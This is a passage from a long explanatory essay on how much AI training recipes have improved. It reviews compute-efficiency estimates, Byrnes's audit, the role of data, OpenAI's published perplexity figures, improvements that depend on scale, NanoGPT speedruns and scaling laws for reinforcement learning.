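| The same study, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.2× |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025, overall guess | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2× to 200× | 4.5× |
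| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× | 1.7× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.2× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Scher's and Ho's guesses have 80% intervals, most of the others have 95% intervals, and the range for the direct observations, 2× to 400×, is just their spread. Over six months, Ho's interval runs from 1.4× to 7.1×, so half a year of work on the recipe could be equivalent to anywhere from 40% more compute to about seven times as much.

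These studies mostly measure pre-training, which leaves a large gap. Some capture part of the benefit of post-training, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate its trend properly. Anthropic once informally put the trend at 3× a year, without giving reasons. Developers can also train towards benchmarks, in which case measured progress exceeds useful progress. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism, because models do generalize to some extent.

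Ho defends "several times a year" mainly because quite different approaches all give results consistent with it. One of his comparisons, cleaner than most, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts that difference into compute using the scores of GPT models without reasoning, and gets a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Moonshot's estimate for Kimi K3, 2.5× in a year, falls in the same range. It is more trustworthy than most in one respect, because Moonshot used its own scaling curves and didn't have to guess at anyone's compute, but it covers only one developer and only pre-training loss.

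So 3× a year looks reasonable for pre-training alone. The 10× figure for all training depends on a judgement about a part of the recipe that nobody has measured well, and Ho says his answer might change from day to day.

### Byrnes's audit

Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency gains of 10× a year would make the newer recipe about a million times as efficient. That looks odd because the two models have much the same basic design.

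Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, which compounds to about 16,000× over seven years. Steven Byrnes tried to find the improvements one by one in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with 2× to 3×, and five smaller changes, such as a better way to encode each token's position, with less than 1.5× together. He allows another 2× for newer techniques that his main source didn't cover. Multiplied together, these come to up to about 9×, so he puts the total since 2018 at less than 10×. That is roughly 30% a year, not counting the transformer or the 2022 correction.

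Byrnes suspects that much of the rest of Amodei's figure is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate falls to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5× gain from better software, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the same 60%. Multiplying the growth in compute by the company's software gain counts the same improvement twice. Double counting can also occur when a new chip does less precise arithmetic faster and engineers adapt the training to it. The gains from such work are also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed.

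Readers of the essay supplied evidence for and against Byrnes's suspicion. One collected published figures for the share of their chips' theoretical speed that large training runs achieve: 30% in a 2019 system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. This supports the suspicion, since the engineering seems to have kept the rate about level while the clusters grew.

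The same reader thought that Byrnes had counted far too few improvements. The study he relied on tested only about six, and the reader listed more than a dozen others from DeepSeek and Kimi models, estimating that the Muon optimizer alone gave about 2×. Byrnes had raised his total from 3× to 5× in response to comments like this. The figure is therefore uncertain, but even doubling it would leave it far below 16,000×.

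Others reasonably objected that Byrnes was misreading Amodei, who had given 4× as the current rate and cited 1.68× for 2020. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68× to 4× over five years, the total would be roughly 150×. Byrnes replied that Amodei also describes occasional gains of about 10×, and that three of those would make 1,000×. He therefore reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000× over seven years. But Amodei didn't say how many such gains there had been, so the charge of double counting is plausible but unproven.

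Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 chips for a week and cost about $43,000, whereas nanochat takes eight newer chips for three hours and costs $73. That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, which Byrnes divides up as follows:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
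- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware
- 8× from better data

Only the total and the hardware factor come from data. Byrnes chose the other three factors to show that his account could fit, so they can't confirm it. Dividing the total by the hardware factor leaves a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9× a year. That is well below most of the rates in the table, even though it includes better data. One likely reason is that the comparison uses two very small models with no reasoning training, so it misses whatever helps only large models and most of what post-training has added since 2022.

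### Better data or better algorithms

Even the lowest central estimate in the table, 3× a year, compounds to about 6,600× over eight years. If core algorithms account for about 10× since 2018, most of that gain remains to be explained. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few old changes, above all the transformer, yield larger gains as models grow, which may explain part of the gap. Data probably explains another part.

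In the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and generate large amounts of text for the tasks they want models to do well. They also buy data. Surge AI, which supplies training data made by experts, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Millidge also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which show how much synthetic data can improve a small model.

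Distillation illustrates how large these savings can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30×, excluding the compute used to train BERT, its teacher. Estimates of yearly progress usually exclude the teacher's compute too, because they count only the final model's. Distillation saves compute for a developer that already has a good teacher, but it doesn't help much in building the first model at a new level, since there is no better model to learn from.

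Ho largely accepts Millidge's argument. Models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than changes that need scale. But he isn't convinced that the argument fits the measurements, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Byrnes raises a related difficulty in his replies to readers. As he understands it, the 2024 estimate of 3× a year came from how well models predict a fixed body of text. Better training data should improve those predictions only slightly, but improve benchmark scores much more.

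A comparison of older models shows how hard it is to separate algorithmic improvements from changes in training data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of their compute. One of Byrnes's readers took this as a sign of algorithmic improvements that nobody had listed. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, but in both cases the older model was more efficient, which is a problem for any method that uses release date as a proxy for the quality of the recipe.

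Improvements in data and in algorithms overlap. The tasks used in reinforcement learning are data, but they were no use to language models until someone worked out how to train on them. Programs filter web text to improve it, and models write synthetic text. Since a recipe includes its data, the dispute over how much each contributed doesn't change how much recipes have improved, but it does affect what to expect from them. A better optimizer helps with almost everything and rivals can copy it from a paper, whereas data written for accounting tasks may help little outside accounting, and the next domain needs its own data.

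### OpenAI's pre-training figures

Most of the yearly estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute developers used. In November 2026, OpenAI published some figures of its own in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the models were all tested on the same snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training.

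*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is another name for the pre-training loss, calculated with natural logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives a more intuitive number, the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and Pachocki says it began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Microsoft, which has access to the same test text and uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), followed with 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model.

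The pace increased sharply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, discusses the figures for 13 OpenAI models. In a fit with one bend, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though he says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

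In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to the flat stretch before the bend, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That fits users' experience, since GPT-5.2 was plainly far better. It also means that a yearly rate for pre-training alone misses most of what changed in those years.

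Pre-training methods could have improved even though the loss stayed flat, if OpenAI used its savings to build smaller models that were cheaper to run. We can't tell without the training compute, which OpenAI didn't publish. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis.

Without that, nobody can turn the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 into a compute-equivalent gain. Even the increase in effective compute, which combines better recipes with more chips, depends on two unknown numbers: the scaling exponent for OpenAI's code and the irreducible loss. With no irreducible loss, the drop corresponds to 3.3 times the effective compute if the exponent is 0.15, and 37 times if it is 0.05. With an exponent of 0.15 and an irreducible loss of 0.5, it corresponds to 21 times. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss either, and expects smaller drops to mean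 larger improvements in ability as models approach it.

The measurements may also have flaws. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart might not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the newer models look worse than they are. That could help explain the flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better even if it has improved at nothing else.

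Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. The faster pace in 2026 matters more for how much a recipe can change in six months. Half a year lowered the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models by about 0.011 at the 2022 to 2025 pace, but lowers it by 0.078 at the 2026 pace, as much as three and a half years did before.

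## Why some improvements pay off only with more compute

A scale-dependent improvement is a recipe change whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute. It may help little in a small run and a great deal in a large one.

The scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose the reducible loss is A × C^(−a) under the old recipe and B × C^(−b) under the new one. A laboratory trains a model with the new recipe, using compute C. To match it, the old recipe would need an amount of compute C_old such that

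A × C_old^(−a) = B × C^(−b).

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the gain:

G = C_old / C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

If b exceeds a, the gain grows with compute. With b/a = 1.2, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A 2× gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP would grow to about 50× at 10²⁵ FLOP, even with no change to the recipe.

Such a recipe can be worse than the old one in small runs. If B is larger than A, the gain stays below 1 until compute passes (B/A)^(1/(b − a)). A lab that tests the recipe only below that point will reject it.

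### The transformer's growing lead

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the gains from some improvements depend on scale. It tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which undo one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain, 1.9×, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, to the start of each block. The AdamW optimizer gave a 1.7× gain over a simpler method, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.4×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

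The comparison started from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern recipe should be 21.7 times as efficient, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts. Swapping one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each new component contributes.

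Even the 7.9× applies only to one level of loss. At a lower loss, which took the transformer roughly 27 times as much compute to reach, its advantage over the LSTM was 29×. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a ratio of about 1.4, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Most other changes gave a nearly constant gain. Removing four of the main improvements made since 2017 together lowered the transformer's exponent only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089.

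### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's rule

The second large change whose benefit depends on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. When the budget grows tenfold, its rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text. For the same tenfold increase, the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended making both about 3.2 times as large.

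Lourie and colleagues report that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models. One was whether to count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model. Another was the length of the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. A fixed-length warm-up takes up too much of a short training run.

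Kaplan's rule wasted little compute at the scale of the experiments it was based on. Gundlach and colleagues assume Chinchilla's loss formula is correct and calculate how much compute a developer would save by switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. The gain grows from almost exactly 1× (no saving) at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 11× at 3 × 10²³, roughly GPT-3's training compute.

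But developers didn't necessarily follow Kaplan's rule. At GPT-3's compute budget, it would have meant a model about three times the size of GPT-3, trained on a third as much text. By the same loss formula, correcting OpenAI's actual split between model size and training text is equivalent to only about a 3× increase in compute.

### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. They attribute 352× to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× to Chinchilla's rule and 2.6× to everything else, for a total of 3,360×. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the same period is only about 20×, less than the 32× they expect from ten years of Moore's law. So people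 training small models have gained far less from better algorithms than the largest laboratories have.

This means any yearly rate of progress is correct only relative to a chosen reference model. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same recipe but more compute, in line with the historical trend. Measured against an LSTM, the model's compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year without any new discovery, because the transformer's lead widens with compute. Measured against a transformer without experts, the gain stays at 2× (the value that Gundlach and colleagues assume), so the measured rate of progress is zero.

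Most of the yearly estimates of algorithmic progress don't account for the possibility that some improvements pay off only with more compute. For example, the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a recipe change adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. If that assumption is wrong, a steady yearly gain could come largely from old ideas working better in bigger training runs, and it would be weak evidence of how often researchers find new ones.

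### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. The power laws fit very well in that range, but the 3,360× figure comes from extending them across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in his essay for Epoch AI. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930× in an ICML 2026 abstract, about twice the latest figure. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at scale, so better settings might narrow the transformer's lead.

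The share of progress that comes from scale-dependent changes has been steadier, at close to 90% in both versions. However, that share depends on the reconstruction, which leaves out data and post-training and counts mixture-of-experts designs as a 2× gain at every scale.

For newer designs, 2× is probably too low. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, grows as a power of compute. They predicted that a very sparse design would be more than 7 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens, and the sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is stronger evidence than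 the LSTM comparison in one way, because they tested the prediction near the scale it was made for. The size of the advantage is still unclear, though, because Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that puts it at 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

Dwarkesh's post *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined representative model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, and better model recipes gave 3.7×. This fits with what Gundlach and colleagues found, since the comparison starts after the arrival of the transformer and uses too little compute for most scale-dependent gains to show. The post also suggests that the main benefit of many model changes was to make large runs possible, for example by keeping them stable,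 which compute-equivalent gains measured in small runs don't capture.

### Evidence from training speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that provides a detailed record of progress at a fixed scale. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The winner is the run that reaches a target loss on a specified collection of web text in the least time.

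In early 2024 the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes. Contestants had cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, 33 times as fast as the starting point. Nearly all of the improvement came from needing fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1×.

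In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach spreads the total over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019, which gives about 1.6× a year. Counting only the two years of the contest would give more than 5× a year. The slower rate is probably a better guide to the field, because contestants began with an old design and could adopt years of published ideas at once. It is well below the usual estimates of 3× or more a year for pre-training. This gap would be expected if much of the progress in pre-training needs better data or larger models, because the contest rules out both.

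The speedrun offers little sign of gains that grow with scale. In the contest's track for larger models, with about 350 million parameters, the gains are similar but slightly smaller. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the winning tricks probably won't scale. A few, such as a learning-rate adjustment that happens to suit a model with 124 million parameters, may work only at one size. But the improvements also included Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot and DeepSeek now use in models with more than a trillion parameters.

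Further improvements are taking more labour and compute, even at this tiny scale. METR (2026) estimates that each additional 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. They cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

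### Gains that shrink as models grow

Some improvements help small models but help large ones less or even harm them. Heavy filtering of web text is one example. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. At low compute, models trained on the unfiltered sample did worst. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over the data.

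A likely explanation is that filtering keeps a small model from wasting its limited capacity on junk but leaves a large model with too little to learn from. Large models even benefited from extra web pages with the words in random order. Such pages still show which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a scrambled sentence about the capital of France.

This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of a Common Crawl collection could become better than filtering them at around 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 500,000 times the compute used to pre-train K2-Horizon's flagship.

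The evidence on optimizers is more disputed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW. The best of them, including Muon, trained models with 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion only about 1.1 times as fast. Many earlier claims of a 2× speedup relied on a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular set-up, changing only the learning rate doubled AdamW's speed.

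Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that poorly chosen settings in the larger models were to blame. They worked out how the learning rate and other settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they used these rules, but its advantage quickly disappeared when they used the wrong ones.

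The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 1.1× comes from models trained on eight times as much data as Chinchilla's rule recommends. Still, Qiu and colleagues show that an improvement can seem to fail at scale because nobody adjusted the settings correctly.

### Why small tests mislead

Small models are more sensitive to bad settings. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. In models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations did, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. If a researcher tries only a few combinations, a small-scale comparison of two recipes may favour the one that happened to get better settings.

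Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization step and found that the now standard placement scaled better across the sizes they tried. Their fitted curves predicted that the other placement would eventually win if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that the standard placement would stay ahead if both had the same one. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small runs because their losses are still so far above it.

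Small training runs can also misjudge which data recipes will work best for larger models, though lowering the learning rate can help. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of data recipes was below 0.75, but it rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower learning rates.

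Some ideas fail in small tests even with better tuning, because they need a capable model to work on. Epoch AI points out that training GPT-2 on human preferences or training it to reason would probably have been a waste of time. However, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Large runs can also have new problems, like the repeated jumps in loss that DeepSeek had to fix in V4.

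Small experiments can still be very useful. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which models trained with 1,000 times less compute accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model. But it stresses that small experiments alone can't establish whether their results will hold at a larger scale.

### What it costs to try a new recipe

Experiments need much more compute as models grow, because the training data have to grow in proportion. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or about 65,000 runs with 4 million. They note that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than the final training run.

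A laboratory therefore has to decide how much compute to use on testing an idea before it knows whether the idea works. If a change with b/a = 1.2 would double the efficiency of the laboratory's largest run, the gain in a test with a tenth of that run's compute would be only about 1.26×, which differences in tuning could easily hide. With a hundredth of the compute, it would be 0.8×, so the change would look harmful. The laboratory therefore needs about a tenth of its largest run's compute to have a fair chance of detecting this one improvement. Ten such tests use as much compute as the run, and most of the ideas tested may be worthless.

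This favours laboratories with the most compute, which can test more ideas at scale and gain more from the ones that work. It also means that growth in compute makes some improvements easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible version would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, if not 1,000 times.

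If compute stopped growing, the returns from improvements that laboratories already use would stop rising, and new improvements that pay off only in larger runs would be harder to discover. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would face the same limits. But they could still pursue better data and improvements that work equally well at every scale, so a halt in compute growth would probably slow but not stop progress in training recipes.

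## How far reinforcement learning can be scaled

Researchers have fitted scaling curves to pre-training since 2020, but reinforcement learning had no comparable study until late 2025. By then laboratories were already increasing reinforcement learning compute very fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Recipes change most often in post-training, so how much new ones can add depends heavily on its limits.

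### One training step

In most of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a step of RLVR starts with 48 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to each, with up to 12,288 tokens of thinking and 2,048 more for the solution. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As in DeepSeek's method for R1, the training procedure calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the 16 answers to the same problem from that answer's reward. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch and updates the model. The update affects every token of an answer in the same direction, because the procedure doesn't measure which tokens mattered. If an answer contains a good idea but fails because of an arithmetic slip, training makes both the idea and the slip less likely.

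A group teaches the model nothing if its answers are all right or all wrong. For example, 16 right answers each have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. Hard problems therefore need many attempts, and problems the model can never solve are useless no matter how many attempts it makes. Problems also stop being useful once the model has mastered them, so Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any that it solves at least 90% of the time.

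In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generate answers and the other 16 update the model. The answers may come from a copy of the model that is up to eight updates old. To correct for this, the procedure weights each token by its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. It limits this ratio so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

### The ceiling and the speed of reaching it

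Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) to find out how performance grows with compute. They measured the pass rate, the share of answers that are right, on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, worked badly here. It implied a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the first half of the longest run, but the real curve levelled off near 65%.

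That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These are good predictions, but they extend to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas researchers extend pre-training curves over several orders of magnitude. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so a smaller difference between recipes is weak evidence that one is better.

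Some choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the older loss function, DAPO, with CISPO also helped a lot. DAPO ignores many tokens whose probability ratio has moved too far, while CISPO keeps them but caps their weight. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues put problem selection in this group too, although dropping mastered problems raised the ceiling in their own test.

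They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time. Almost every version reached the same ceiling within the margin of error, even the one without the more precise arithmetic. They differed mainly in speed. A change that prevents one kind of instability apparently matters less when the rest of the recipe is already stable. But the extra precision did help the larger model, so it would have been a mistake to leave it out because it made no difference at 8 billion parameters.

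The ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the smaller model's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but slowed its early progress.

Batch size had a similar effect. With 768 answers per step, the fitted values are A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. With 2,048 answers, they are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30 (an assumption for this example), the curves give:

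| GPU-hours | 768 answers per step | 2,048 answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The small batch scores higher until about 38,000 GPU-hours, although the crossover ranges from about 30,000 to 57,000 for starting pass rates between 0 and 0.40. A lab that compared only the scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the recipe that ends lower. If it fitted curves to both runs, it could see that the small batch had almost stopped improving.

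But the curve doesn't always show a ceiling early. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a log-linear curve to two 200-step runs. On a log-linear curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs were continued to step 350, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while one trained on mathematics and coding began to level off. By contrast, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which applies the S-curve to theorem proving, reports that the estimated ceiling moved by only 1.1% when random halves of the data were missing. The estimate is therefore stable, but only a much longer run could confirm it.

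### Dividing compute between problems and answers

A laboratory also has to decide how to spend a run's budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, break it into three factors:

total answers = problems per step × answers per problem × steps.

In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. Fewer answers per problem give faster progress at first, because the model gets more updates for the same compute, but progress stops sooner. With 32 problems per step, 2,048 answers per problem did no better than 512. The number of problems per step made little difference within a moderate range.

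On easy problems, which the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, extra answers made success more reliable. On hard problems, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts, the extra answers included rare successes that training could then reinforce, as the formula for mixed groups would suggest. A bonus for varied output, combined with a penalty for drifting from the base model, worked best on the easy set but destabilised training on the hard one. A laboratory that moves on to harder problems may therefore have to change its recipe as well as its data.

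Khatri and colleagues had found almost no difference between 8 and 32 answers per problem when the total batch stayed the same. The results are compatible, since 8 to 32 is a narrow range and the team expected clearer differences in much larger batches.

### Long tasks with tools

An agent that searches the web or repairs software may act dozens of times before it receives a reward. Each attempt takes more compute than answering a mathematics problem, and one reward has to serve as feedback on many more decisions.

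*Long-MDR* (2026) describes training research agents with 128,000 tokens of context and more than 75 rounds of tool use. Simply extending the usual recipe was inefficient because the model at first made poor use of the long, compute-intensive attempts. Later, its outputs lost variety, and progress could stall before performance reached its limit. The solution was to begin with on-policy distillation, lengthen the tasks gradually, and intervene when variety fell too far.

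The reward design matters too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to plan trips. Bigger models did better under every reward design, but the size of the gain varied. Under one design, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 15.8 percentage points.

Practice tasks need to be varied as well as numerous. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models on different mixtures of synthetic tasks and tested how well the models' skills carried over to new benchmarks. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding more tasks. If this also holds for real software, developers will need to keep building new kinds of environments, which is harder than writing more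 tasks for the ones they have.

Still, long tasks don't rule out steady scaling. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes log-linear improvement over thousands of steps in separate runs for scientific reasoning and agentic coding.

### Toby Ord's argument

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning yields little ability per unit of compute and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) goes through his calculation and replies to it.

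Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because the training line is roughly half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take around 10,000 times the compute.

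Ord also revisited Epoch AI's estimate that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain. After accounting for the extra text the model writes even with extended thinking off, he attributed 63% to 92% of the improvement in scores to longer output, depending on the test. Developers pay for that output every time someone uses the model.

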